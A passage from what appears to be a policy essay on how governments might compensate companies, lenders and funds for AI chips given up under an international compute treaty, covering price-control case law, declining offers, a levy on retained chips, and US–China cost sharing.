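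Price controls could also lower the compensation the government owes. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned 760,000 pounds of pepper from a company that had stockpiled 17 million. The company wanted 22 cents a pound, but the legal maximum was 6.63 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded the legal maximum, even though the company said this pepper had cost it 12.7 cents a pound. The Court warned that higher awards would encourage owners to hold back essential goods until the government took them, and it refused to add anything for the price the pepper might have fetched after the war. The ruling relied heavily on the needs of a war economy and on price controls that applied to everyone, so it might not cover a price ceiling that Congress set for chips just before taking them.

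A payment that falls over time discourages owners from waiting to surrender their chips, but it doesn't address early buying. Germany reduced its maximum bid from €165,000 per megawatt in the first coal auction to €89,000 in the last, and planned to order later closures without compensation. For chips, the payment would have to fall by more than an owner could earn by waiting. At CoreWeave's $6,000 a year, a chip brings in $1,500 a quarter before running costs, so an offer of $18,750 would have to drop by up to 8% in the first quarter. A falling payment works best in a voluntary scheme, because if the government eventually takes the chips by force, a court could order it to pay their market value however late the owner was.

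### Whether owners should bear the loss

Some people would object to paying the owners at all. The largest owners are among the richest companies in the world, and their shareholders accepted risk in the hope of large profits. Several AI leaders have said publicly that the technology might be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes very badly wrong for civilisation. Investors who heard such warnings could have foreseen regulation. Payment would also reward the companies that bought the most chips, and promising it would make investing in the next dangerous technology less risky.

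The main argument for compensation is that owners who expect a fair price have a reason to report the chips they hold. If they expect nothing, they will lobby against a treaty, challenge it in court and perhaps hide chips. The resulting delay could easily be worse than the expense of paying them, if the danger is as serious as the treaty's supporters believe. Besides technology giants, the losers would include lenders, pension funds and universities, many of which had no say in how fast companies developed AI.

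Owners may agree to a limit without full compensation, because it would probably raise the value of the chips they keep. A company that gives up half its chips breaks even if the other half doubles in value. Governments could therefore tax the remaining chips to pay for the ones given up. If American companies gave up five million of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents they held at the end of 2025, covering a cost of $48 billion to $94 billion over five years would take a levy of about $900 to $1,750 a year on each remaining chip. That is 15% to 29% of the revenue CoreWeave earned per chip, and companies could pass part of the levy on to customers.

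Such a levy would leave the cost in the United States. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would contribute to the budget for its institutions. If that budget also covered compensation, China would be helping to pay American companies, which own nearly all the surplus. The United States paid to dismantle Soviet missiles because it wanted them gone and Russia was short of money. China might also want its rival to have fewer chips, but it could reasonably argue that Google can afford the loss without China's help.
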